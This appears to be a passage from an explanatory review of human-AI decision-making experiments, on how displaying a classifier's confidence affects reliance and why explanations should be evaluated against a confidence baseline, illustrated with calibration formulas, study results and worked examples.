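# Showing model confidence as the baseline for judging explanations in human-AI teams

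## Human-AI decisions, model confidence and appropriate reliance

In AI-assisted decision making, a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might predict whether a patient will return to hospital or whether a defendant will reoffend. Organisations keep a person in charge because the model makes mistakes, law or ethics may require a human decision, and people often have information about a case that the model lacks. This works well only if the person can tell the model's good recommendations from its bad ones.

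Designers can help by displaying the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each prediction being correct. They can also display an explanation of why the model made that prediction. Most classifiers already compute a confidence value, so showing it takes almost no extra work, while an explanation requires extra software to produce and extra time to read. Anyone who wants to justify an explanation therefore has to show that people decide better with it than with the prediction and its confidence alone.

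### One case from input to final answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked crowd workers to guess whether people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. One profile describes a married white man of 50 with 10 years of education, who works 40 hours a week in an executive or managerial job in the private sector. Each attribute has a number beside it that gives the chance, out of ten, that someone with that attribute earns more than $50,000. His occupation has a 5 and his education has a 2. These numbers gave the workers some of the background knowledge an expert would have.

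The participant first answers without help. Suppose she guesses "below". The screen then shows the model's prediction, "above", with a message that the model is correct 7 times out of 10 on similar individuals. Since the two answers differ, she has to choose between them. (If they had matched, the software would have recorded the shared answer as final.) She then learns which answer was right, and gains 5 cents for a correct final answer or loses 2 cents for a wrong one.

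A person accepts the AI's prediction if her final answer matches it and rejects it otherwise. Under this definition, a prediction counts as accepted even if she already held the same view. Researchers who want to isolate changes of mind use the switch rate, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first giving a different one.

### Where the confidence value comes from

A neural network does not produce a probability directly. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the usual conversion. For a yes-or-no task, the sigmoid function squeezes the logit *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

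$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0.85 for "above $50,000" becomes a probability of 0.70. The model predicts the more likely class, and its confidence is the probability of that class. If the probability of "above" were 0.30, the model would predict "below", again with a confidence of 0.70. Confidence in a two-class task is therefore never less than 0.5, and a displayed confidence of 50% means the model rates both classes as equally likely.

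With more than two classes the network computes one logit for each, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the first class, with a confidence of 0.67.

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that a model is right 70% of the time when it outputs 0.70. The user guide of a widely used software library, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, warns that some classifiers give poor probability estimates and that some give none. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases on which it states a given confidence, the share it gets right equals that confidence, as when seven out of ten cases at 0.7 turn out correct, to take an example from Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. In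 symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, because any single prediction is either right or wrong. This is why the message on the census screen refers to "individuals similar to this one". Developers can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on cases with known answers and correct for it. Zhang and colleagues checked their models and found that confidence closely matched accuracy.

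A model that is right in 80% of cases and reports 0.80 confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which predictions to doubt. To help with that, confidence must be higher on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, a property called discrimination. The term also applies to people, who discriminate well if they accept correct predictions much more often than incorrect ones.

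### What an explanation looks like

Explanations for tabular data often consist of feature weights. In a second experiment on the census task, Zhang and colleagues drew a bar for each attribute, orange if it pushed the prediction towards "above $50,000" and blue if it pushed it towards "below". Longer bars meant larger contributions. The researchers computed the lengths with the Shapley method from game theory, which divides a total among the parties that contributed to it. Another bar showed the starting point, a person with average values on every attribute, who probably earns less than $50,000. The model predicted "above" if the orange bars had a greater total length than the blue ones.

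For text, designers usually highlight words in place. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. For one review, the AI wrongly recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence. The screen highlighted the most positive sentence in the colour of the "positive" button and, because the confidence was low, also highlighted the most negative sentence as a counter-argument. One of the researchers had picked these sentences by hand to test how much good explanations could help. In other versions, a program called LIME picked the phrases that most influenced the model's prediction.

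Both designs are meant to help people notice when the reasons for a prediction make no sense. Zhang and colleagues describe another way an explanation might help. When the model is unsure, the bars may be so evenly matched that no attribute stands out, which may make the person wary. This is plausible, but such a chart would give the person roughly the same information as a confidence of 0.55, and less directly.

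### The four outcomes

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's correct predictions and rejecting its incorrect ones. Overreliance means accepting incorrect predictions, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, about ten of which use these definitions. Others split the outcomes further by the person's first answer.

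Suppose a person works through 100 yes-or-no cases and sees only the AI's prediction for each. The AI is right on 80 of them. The person accepts 72 of the 80 correct predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI correct (80 cases)** | Appropriate reliance: 72 cases, final answer right | Underreliance: 8 cases, final answer wrong |
| **AI incorrect (20 cases)** | Overreliance: 12 cases, final answer wrong | Appropriate reliance: 8 cases, final answer right |

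The team scores 72 + 8 = 80, the same as the AI would have scored by itself. The person accepts 90% of the correct predictions and only 60% of the incorrect ones, but she overturns as many right answers as she corrects wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, the team's score always equals the AI's score, plus the errors the person catches, minus the correct answers she overturns. With more options, the team can score lower than this, because a person can rightly reject the AI's answer and then pick another wrong one. This can happen with the law-school admission questions that Bansal and colleagues also used, which had four choices each.

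Very different behaviour can produce a score of 80. Someone who accepts every prediction gets 80, with 20 cases of overreliance, and so does someone who catches all 20 errors but also rejects 20 correct predictions. If a new display makes the AI more persuasive, a person who used to accept 84 predictions might accept 92, of which 76 are correct and 16 incorrect. An experimenter who looked only at acceptance would report that the display worked, but the person's score is 76 + 4, which is still 80.

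Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the person in the example would score 70 unaided, the AI's help raises her score by ten points, but the team falls short of complementary performance because the AI would score just as well without her. A score of 81 would be enough. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) report in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that researchers have rarely observed complementary performance. They trace the potential for it to differences in information and capability. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while the model has only the pixels of the scan. Even with the same information, a person and a model may process it differently and so make different mistakes. Where they make the same mistakes, the person can do little to correct the model.

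These definitions classify a decision by its result, but a designer can influence only the decision itself. A person who accepts predictions at a calibrated confidence of 0.9, and has no better evidence of her own, is choosing sensibly, yet about one in ten of those choices will count as overreliance. Some overreliance is therefore unavoidable even when people use an imperfect adviser well, so it makes more sense to ask whether a display reduces overreliance without raising underreliance by as much or more than to ask whether it eliminates overreliance.

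### What a baseline condition does

An experiment on AI advice shows different groups different versions of the screen, called conditions. The baseline is the condition researchers compare the others against. A score of 80 in a group that saw explanations doesn't show whether the explanations helped, since the same people might have scored 80 without them. If researchers assign people to groups at random and keep the cases, pay and other instructions the same, the difference in scores between two groups estimates the effect of the difference between their screens.

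The baseline determines what the experiment measures. In a bare-prediction condition, the AI shows people only its prediction. A confidence baseline adds the confidence value, and an explanation condition adds an explanation to both. The difference between the explanation condition and bare predictions combines the effects of the confidence value and the explanation, so isolating the explanation's effect requires a comparison with the confidence baseline.

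Bansal and colleagues made that comparison, with around 100 people in each condition. They also ran a group with no AI, which they needed to test for complementary performance. In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed explanations instead of confidence values. That design can test which of the two helps people more, but not what an explanation adds when people can already see the model's confidence.

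### Origins in automation research

Well before anyone tested explanations of classifiers, researchers were studying when people should rely on machines, mostly in cockpits, on ships and in factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that work and opens with cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of the controllers at risk. The review calls these failures misuse and disuse, terms it took from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* applies the terms to a system that gives advice, where misuse means accepting incorrect advice and disuse means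 rejecting correct advice. The concepts of overreliance and underreliance come directly from these two.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. For example, someone may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, arguing that a person and a machine can then outperform either alone. Besides a correct overall level of trust, they wanted trust to differ clearly between more and less capable systems (resolution) and to follow changes in capability from moment to moment (temporal specificity). A single figure for a system's overall reliability cannot support this kind of trust, because the figure stays the same when the situation changes.

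McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots use a decision aid better when they can see its confidence change. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other saw its continually updated confidence. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The groups were small, but the baseline was demanding. The comparison pilots already knew the system's overall reliability, so the gain came from seeing confidence that changed with the situation.

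From about 2019, user studies in explainable AI, which develops explanations of model predictions, brought similar questions to classifiers and crowd workers. In an early study, Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews and compared several kinds of AI help, including explanations, with no help. People alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. Bansal and colleagues put people's accuracy with help at about 75%, a large improvement but still 12 points below the model alone. Zhang and colleagues found that every kind of help in the study had made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was correct. When a model is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy.

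## How showing confidence changes what people accept and reject

When people see a model's confidence, they may accept more or fewer of its predictions regardless of whether the predictions are correct, as happened with every kind of help in Lai and Tan's study. They may instead become more selective, accepting more correct predictions and fewer incorrect ones.

The person who accepted 84 of 100 predictions, 72 of them correct and 12 incorrect, scored 80. Suppose that when she can see the AI's confidence, she still accepts 84, but 76 of these are correct and 8 are incorrect. She now gets 76 cases right by accepting and 12 right by rejecting, for a score of 88. The whole gain comes from better choices about which predictions to accept, since she accepts the same number as before.

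Experimenters often check whether people are selective, meaning that they follow high-confidence predictions more than low-confidence ones. Selectivity improves decisions more when the confidence values separate correct predictions from incorrect ones well, and when people have a better answer of their own in cases where the model's confidence is low.

### More switching on confident predictions

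Zhang and colleagues gave their census task to 72 crowd workers, half of whom saw the model's confidence. The researchers also varied whether people saw the model's prediction before choosing between its answer and their own, and whether the model's input included the marital status of the person in each profile. This made eight groups of nine. Everyone practised on 20 profiles, learning the right answer each time, and then judged 40 more.

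The 40 profiles came in equal numbers from five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so participants saw more low-confidence cases than in a random sample. This lowered the model's accuracy to 75%, from 84% on ordinary test cases. People working alone were right 65% of the time, so the model's lead over them was much smaller than in Lai and Tan's study.

Participants who couldn't see the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often in every confidence band. Those who could see it switched much more often when it was above 80%, about as often as the other group between 60% and 80%, and perhaps slightly less often below 60%. Showing confidence therefore increased switching overall (p = .035) and made it depend more on the model's confidence (p < .001 for the difference in pattern between the groups).

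The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. They could not judge whether the model's answer looked sensible, so they had to rely on its confidence and their own doubts. How often people switched did not detectably change when they were told that they knew a profile's marital status and the model did not. That was reasonable, since the model was almost as accurate without this information (83%) as with it.

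Medical users seem to respond similarly. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that in a breast cancer task, low AI confidence reduced people's trust in the system and their agreement with it, and made them slower to reach a diagnosis.

### Why accuracy stayed the same

Zhang and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence did not significantly improve final accuracy. They had expected it to, because it helped people judge which of the AI's predictions to accept. They had also expected people with the AI's help to be more accurate than the AI alone on its low-confidence cases, but they weren't.

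In a yes-or-no task, choosing between the person's answer and the model's matters only when they disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. When the model was confident, the case was usually easy for people too, so they seldom disagreed with it and had few chances to gain by switching to its answer. When the model was unsure, people also found the case hard and were still slightly less accurate than the model, so keeping their own answer was no better than switching.

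A hypothetical example shows how little accuracy there is left to gain. Suppose that on high-confidence cases the model is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and that their errors are independent. Only the model is right on 19% of these cases and only the person on 4%, so they disagree on 23%. If a confidence display makes the person switch to the model's answer in an extra fifth of the disagreements, her accuracy on these cases rises by three percentage points. On low-confidence cases, suppose the model is right 55% of the time and the person 52%. They disagree on half of these cases, and the model is right in only slightly more than half of the disagreements. If she switches in a fifth fewer of them, her accuracy falls by about half a point. Averaged over all five confidence bands, the display might raise accuracy by about one point.

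The experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size. Each half produced 1,440 final answers. Even if every answer were independent, the difference in accuracy between the halves would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is evidence against a large gain from showing confidence on this task, but it does not rule out a small one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence would help more if people and the model made different mistakes. Participants in their study had almost no other evidence to use when the model's confidence was low, because the model had learned from the same attributes they saw on the screen. Hiding marital status from one version of the model probably gave people too little extra knowledge to make a difference.

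### Feature weights instead of confidence

For their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine more people and showed them the coloured bars described earlier, without the confidence value. They compared these nine with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw only the predictions and one that saw predictions with confidence.

People who saw the bars switched about equally often whether the model's confidence was high or low, as did people who saw only its predictions. Those who saw the bars also switched significantly less often than those who saw confidence. Accuracy was slightly lower with the bars, but the differences among the three groups were not significant.

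The researchers suspect that people without training in machine learning didn't realise that evenly matched bars meant the model was unsure, and instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status often had one of the longest bars, and it is a sensible predictor of income even when the model is unsure. People who judged explanations by whether they were plausible would therefore have had little reason to doubt the uncertain predictions.

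This account of how an explanation can fail is believable, but it is based on only nine people. They also joined separately and were not randomly assigned alongside the other two groups, so they may differ from them in other ways. A different chart, or instruction in how to read this one, might have worked better.

### When the classifier is better or worse than the person

Zhang and colleagues' model was moderately better than its users. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) compared classifiers that were worse than people, about as good, and better. Their 135 participants each sorted 192 pictures into 16 categories, such as cat, truck and oven. Visual noise made many of the pictures hard to recognise. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, answered again and then learned the correct answer. Each participant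 worked with one classifier throughout and either always or never saw its confidence.

The researchers report their results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table shows how those odds changed when people saw the model's confidence.

| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
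| About as accurate as people | No significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

A change in odds is larger than the corresponding change in accuracy. For someone who is right 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. Raising them by 14% takes accuracy to about 77%, and lowering them by 23% takes it to about 70%.

When people saw the best classifier's confidence, they changed their answers less often and were right more often. Because they changed fewer answers, they probably gained by choosing better when to follow the AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that without confidence values, people relied on their general impression of a good classifier and deferred to it even when they were sure of their own answer and the AI was unsure. When people saw the worst classifier's confidence, they changed more answers and were less accurate. Its confidence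 values also matched its accuracy least well, which may have misled them, but the experiment can't separate the effect of poor confidence values from that of poor predictions.

A larger problem is that the two displays differed in more than confidence. People in the confidence condition saw all 16 categories, with darker green for those to which the AI assigned higher probability. The others saw only the AI's top choice, in a fixed green. Suppose the AI's top choice for a noisy picture is "dog", with "cat" and "bear" in paler green. Someone who first answered "chair" might change her answer to "cat", an alternative the other group's display didn't show. The researchers would count this as a switch even though she hadn't adopted the AI's prediction. Some of the extra switching, and some of the change in accuracy, may therefore come from the list of alternatives. To isolate confidence, an experiment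 should show the same single prediction in both conditions and add only its probability to one of them.

The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 participants, and the paper describes no adjustment for each person having supplied 192 answers. If none was made, the results are less certain than the published intervals suggest. The paper also does not report separately how often people changed their answers when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which would have tested selectivity directly.

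In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten law-school admission questions and arranged for the AI to be right on six. Twenty participants saw only the AI's answer, and another twenty also saw the probability it gave each option.

| | Answer only | Answer and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was correct | 62.5% | 55.0% |
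| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Final accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% |

People who saw probabilities were 7.5 percentage points less accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer on questions the AI got right, and 7.5 points more accurate on questions it got wrong. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, their overall accuracy was slightly lower. They seem to have accepted fewer of the AI's answers in general, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI had been right on four questions instead of six, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy by 1.5 points. With only 20 people in each group, though, differences of this size could easily be chance. The same researchers again found no significant difference in accuracy between the two conditions on a set of visual puzzles.

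### How sure people are of themselves

People compare the AI's answer with their own, so their self-confidence affects what they accept. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people adopted its prediction 42% of the time if their self-confidence was low and 23% if it was high. In a smaller study with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

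This behaviour is sensible if the person's confidence and the model's are both calibrated. Someone who is 60% sure that a person earns less than $50,000 should usually accept the opposite prediction from a model with 70% confidence, but should usually keep their own answer if they are 80% sure. Seeing the model's confidence may also change how confident the person is.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people complete three rounds of 40 income predictions. People worked alone in the first and last rounds. In the middle round, they gave their own answer and self-confidence for each case, then saw the prediction and confidence of an AI that was right 80% of the time and averaged about 80% confidence. People's average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's during that round and only partly moved back in the last. It shifted less among people who learned after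 each case whether they had been right.

Their accuracy did not change with their self-confidence. Participants averaged about 64% without help, and most were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. Moving their confidence towards 80% made these people more overconfident. In the first round, more accurate people tended to be more confident, but the correlation was weak (0.17) and was no longer detectable in the later rounds.

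A confident AI could make people reject good advice by raising their confidence in their own answers. For example, a person who is right 64% of the time might become more sure of herself while working with the AI, with her self-confidence rising from 68% to 76%. She would once have accepted a prediction at 70% confidence, but now she keeps her own answer. Consistent with this, among the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence had more underreliance, less overreliance and lower final accuracy. They seem to have accepted less of the AI's advice overall.

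These last results, however, are correlations across people, and every participant saw the AI's confidence. Without a group that saw only predictions, Li and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drift came from the displayed values and how much from practice or from just working with an AI. They do point out that the AI was not simply raising everyone's confidence, since some people who began above its level became less confident. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) offers more direct evidence that self-confidence matters. Helping people calibrate their self-confidence made their decisions with the AI more accurate and some aspects of their reliance more rational.

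### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

People also judge an AI by its record. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Everyone saw a model's prediction and its confidence, which was always between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for the others. The researchers also told participants that the model had scored either 60% or 90% in earlier tests. After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them, and then judged 20 more.

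Higher displayed confidence made people think the model's predictions were more likely to be correct. In the groups whose model scored 55%, for example, it raised their average estimate of that likelihood by about 7 percentage points. But it did not reliably make people switch to the model's answer. The model's track record had a much stronger effect on switching. In the second set of cases, people who had learned that their model scored 95% switched more often than people whose model had scored 55%, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Displayed confidence had no detectable effect on switching at that stage.

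All participants saw the same 20 predictions in the second set, 16 of which were correct. The good record led people to accept more of these predictions, but it could not help them tell the 16 correct ones from the 4 incorrect ones. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat a score as a fact and confidence as a mere estimate. If so, participants relied heavily on a score based on only 20 cases.

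This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose participants clearly responded to confidence, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant the full range from 50% to 100% and measured whether people followed the more confident predictions more often. Rechkemmer and Yin showed each participant only the lower or the upper part of the range and measured whether people with the more confident model followed it more often overall. Someone who sees only values above 80% may soon treat 82% as low. Confidence could therefore help people choose among one model's predictions with little effect on their general willingness to follow it.

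Everyone in the speed-dating experiment saw the AI's confidence, so neither comparison shows what displaying it adds. The experiment still suggests that if participants are told how accurate the AI has been, every group should get the same information, because a difference in the AI's reported accuracy could easily outweigh the effect of displaying confidence.

### Confident accusations

In the studies so far, higher confidence either increased acceptance or had little effect on it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found a case where people seemed to resist confident verdicts. They asked 373 people to judge whether short personal stories were true, such as an account of a car accident whose writer might have lied to get more insurance money. Participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict as a mark on a scale from −50 (deceptive)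 to +50 (truthful), where marks further from the middle meant more confidence. They then gave their own verdict on an identical scale. The AI was right 54% of the time for half of the participants and 89% of the time for the other half.

People's ratings moved further from the AI's as its confidence rose, especially when it called a story deceptive. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to the accurate AI's verdicts when it was confident. On average, people's ratings were 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when it called a story deceptive, but only 5 points closer to "deceptive" when it called a story true.

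Part of this pattern comes from the way the researchers measured it. A person who ignores the AI and leaves the mark in the middle is 5 points from a hesitant verdict at −5 and 45 points from a confident one at −45. Greater distance from confident verdicts is therefore weak evidence that confidence itself put people off. The difference between accusations and favourable verdicts is more convincing, because the scale is the same length in both directions. Distance, regardless of direction, grew with confidence for accusations but not for favourable verdicts.

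The displayed confidence was also uninformative because the researchers assigned it at random. The more accurate AI was right about 89% of the time whether its displayed confidence was low or high. Departing from its verdicts made people less accurate at every confidence level. The researchers measured how often a true story would receive a more truthful rating than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.90, and people who had seen its verdicts scored 0.76. With the 54% AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant.

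Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. Many people overrate their ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they were better at it than the AI did depart further from its verdicts. People also tend to assume that others are honest, and know that a false accusation can do harm, so they may want more than a high number before they call someone a liar. (The paper also cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that AI confidence changes people's self-confidence. Zhang and colleagues did not measure self-confidence, and the finding matches that of Li and colleagues.)

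If the second explanation is right, people apply a different confidence threshold to each kind of prediction. Someone might accept "truthful" at 60% confidence and reject "deceptive" at 90%. Averaging over both predictions would hide this difference and make people seem to respond only weakly to confidence. Experimenters can check for different thresholds by reporting acceptance at each confidence level separately for each prediction the AI can make.

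## Why an explanation should be compared with displayed confidence

Suppose a company is deciding whether to add explanations to a tool that shows people an AI's predictions. It can compare the explanations with predictions alone, or with predictions shown with the AI's confidence. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Three groups of people judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases with help from the same AI, which is right on 80 of them. The groups differ only in what they see.

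| What people see | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Prediction and explanation | 78 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 78 + 3 = 81 |
| Prediction and confidence | 74 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 74 + 11 = 85 |

The explanations mainly make people more compliant. People with explanations accept 11 more predictions than people without them, and 5 of those 11 are wrong. Without the confidence group, the company would still conclude that explanations help, because they raise the score by a point and almost eliminate underreliance. People who see confidence accept one prediction fewer than people who see only predictions but score five points more, so confidence is the better choice if the company can add only one of the two.

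The example leaves open whether the company should show both. If a fourth group saw confidence and explanations together, it might accept 77 correct and 12 incorrect predictions and score 85. The explanations would then have added nothing. If it accepted the same 77 correct predictions but only 8 incorrect ones, it would score 89. To justify the explanations, the company needs this group to score above 85.

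### Confidence is cheap and usually available

Bansal and colleagues used a confidence baseline because most classifiers can produce a confidence value related to their chance of being wrong, and because earlier research had found that people can make better decisions when they see how uncertain a prediction is. An organisation that can explain its model's predictions can therefore usually display confidence too, so showing the prediction alone is seldom its only alternative to explaining it.

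Providing explanations takes more time and money than displaying confidence. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, had to teach participants to read charts of feature weights, test them on what they had learned and pay them extra for their time. For the law-school questions, Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote them by hand.

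A confidence percentage is quick to read, and people can turn it into a simple rule. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Ninety mentioned its confidence, and 24 of those described using a cut-off, such as accepting any prediction above 85%. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), some participants who had worked with explanations suggested adding the model's confidence in each prediction.

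Even so, many experiments have not included a condition that displays the model's confidence. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people to predict which trees grew in an area. They compared four types of explanation with a control group that saw none. One of their three criteria for a good explanation was that it make people aware of the model's uncertainty, but none of their conditions simply displayed the model's confidence. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, reviewed earlier experiments with language-processing models and found that some of them also lacked this condition.

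### Explanations can reveal confidence

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman distinguishes two ways an explanation can improve a decision. It can give direct evidence about the right answer, or it can help people make better use of what they already see in the case. An estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct is direct evidence, and Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such estimates as explainable AI.

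Many explanations contain some of this direct evidence in a less readable form. The coloured bars in the census task, for example, could show each attribute's contribution in logits. If the starting bar is −1.20, the orange bars add 2.60 and the blue bars subtract 0.55, the total is 0.85, which the sigmoid function converts to a confidence of 0.70. People are unlikely to do this sum, but they might notice that the orange bars are much longer than the blue ones and accept the prediction for that reason. Zhang and colleagues' participants apparently did not read the bars this way, though people with more training might.

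In one highlight design that Bansal and colleagues tested, the counter-argument appeared, in a second colour, only when the model's confidence was below about 89%. Among the 50 book reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 with one colour and 18 of the 25 with two. The beer reviews divided in the same way. A person could have known which predictions to doubt just by counting the colours, without reading the highlighted words. If the comparison group had seen predictions without confidence, the researchers might have credited the words with a benefit that came from the colours. But everyone who worked with the AI saw its confidence, so the colours added nothing about how sure it was.

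An explanation can also make a prediction look more certain than it is. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that methods such as LIME don't account for the model's uncertainty, so an uncertain prediction may come with a convincing explanation. *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021) advises designers to avoid explanations that increase users' trust in an AI's results.

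The evidence that explanations make people surer of themselves is mixed. Cohen and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction first and an explanation afterwards. Average self-confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, but accuracy did not improve. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the question again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in self-confidence among people who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither.

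When an explanation is compared only with no explanation, its content may matter little to the result. In a reanalysis of Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) estimated that highlighting the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over no explanation. Highlighting random words raised it by an estimated 7 points, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Random highlights don't show why the model made a prediction, so they may have helped just by making people more willing to follow a model that was far more accurate than they were.

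### Which conditions to run

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend measuring the person alone, the machine alone, the two together, and the two together with an explanation. Their list does not specify whether people see the model's confidence. Running both versions of each team condition makes six conditions in all:

- the person alone
- the AI alone
- a bare prediction
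- a prediction with confidence (the confidence baseline)
- a prediction with confidence and an explanation (the explanation condition)
- a prediction with an explanation but no confidence

The AI-alone condition needs no participants, because researchers can score the AI's predictions on the same cases. The differences between conditions answer different questions.

| Comparison | What the difference in score shows |
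|---|---|
| Bare prediction minus person alone | What the AI's predictions add |
| Confidence baseline minus bare prediction | What displaying confidence adds |
| Explanation condition minus confidence baseline | What an explanation adds when people can already see confidence |
| Explanation without confidence minus bare prediction | What an explanation adds by itself, including any confidence it reveals |
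| Explanation without confidence minus confidence baseline | Which of the two to show if there is room for only one |
| Explanation condition minus explanation without confidence | What confidence adds when people can already see an explanation |
| Any team minus the better of person alone and AI alone | Whether the team achieves complementary performance |

A researcher who can run only two groups and wants to know whether to add explanations should compare the confidence baseline with the explanation condition. Running all the team conditions also helps show how an explanation works. If the explanation improves results when people see a bare prediction but not when they also see confidence, it may have helped by revealing confidence, or people who can see confidence may have less room to improve. Measuring the difference between these two effects takes about twice as many people per group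 as measuring either effect with the same precision.

These comparisons work only if the groups use the same model. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), every participant saw an image classifier's prediction and confidence, and all but one group also saw explanations. The group without explanations resembles a confidence baseline, but it worked with a different classifier, so a difference in its score could come from the classifier or from the missing explanations.

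A sham explanation, such as random highlights, is a useful extra condition. If it works as well as the real explanation, people are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages with a model's help, and faulty explanations did not significantly reduce how closely they followed its predictions. Participants rated random explanations 4.71 out of 7 on average, not far below the 5.37 they gave to good ones. For long documents, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest a comparison with highlights of words that the document shares with the question. This requires no model, and it would show whether people benefit from the model's reasons or just from help in finding the right passage.

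Researchers can also add the explanation in a second step. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked people to check claims about non-disclosure agreements. Participants could see the model's prediction and confidence before they first answered, then saw the explanation and answered again. Comparing the two answers shows how each person's answer changed, but people sometimes correct themselves just because they get a second chance. A group that answers twice without an explanation would show how often that happens.

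### Explanations for other purposes

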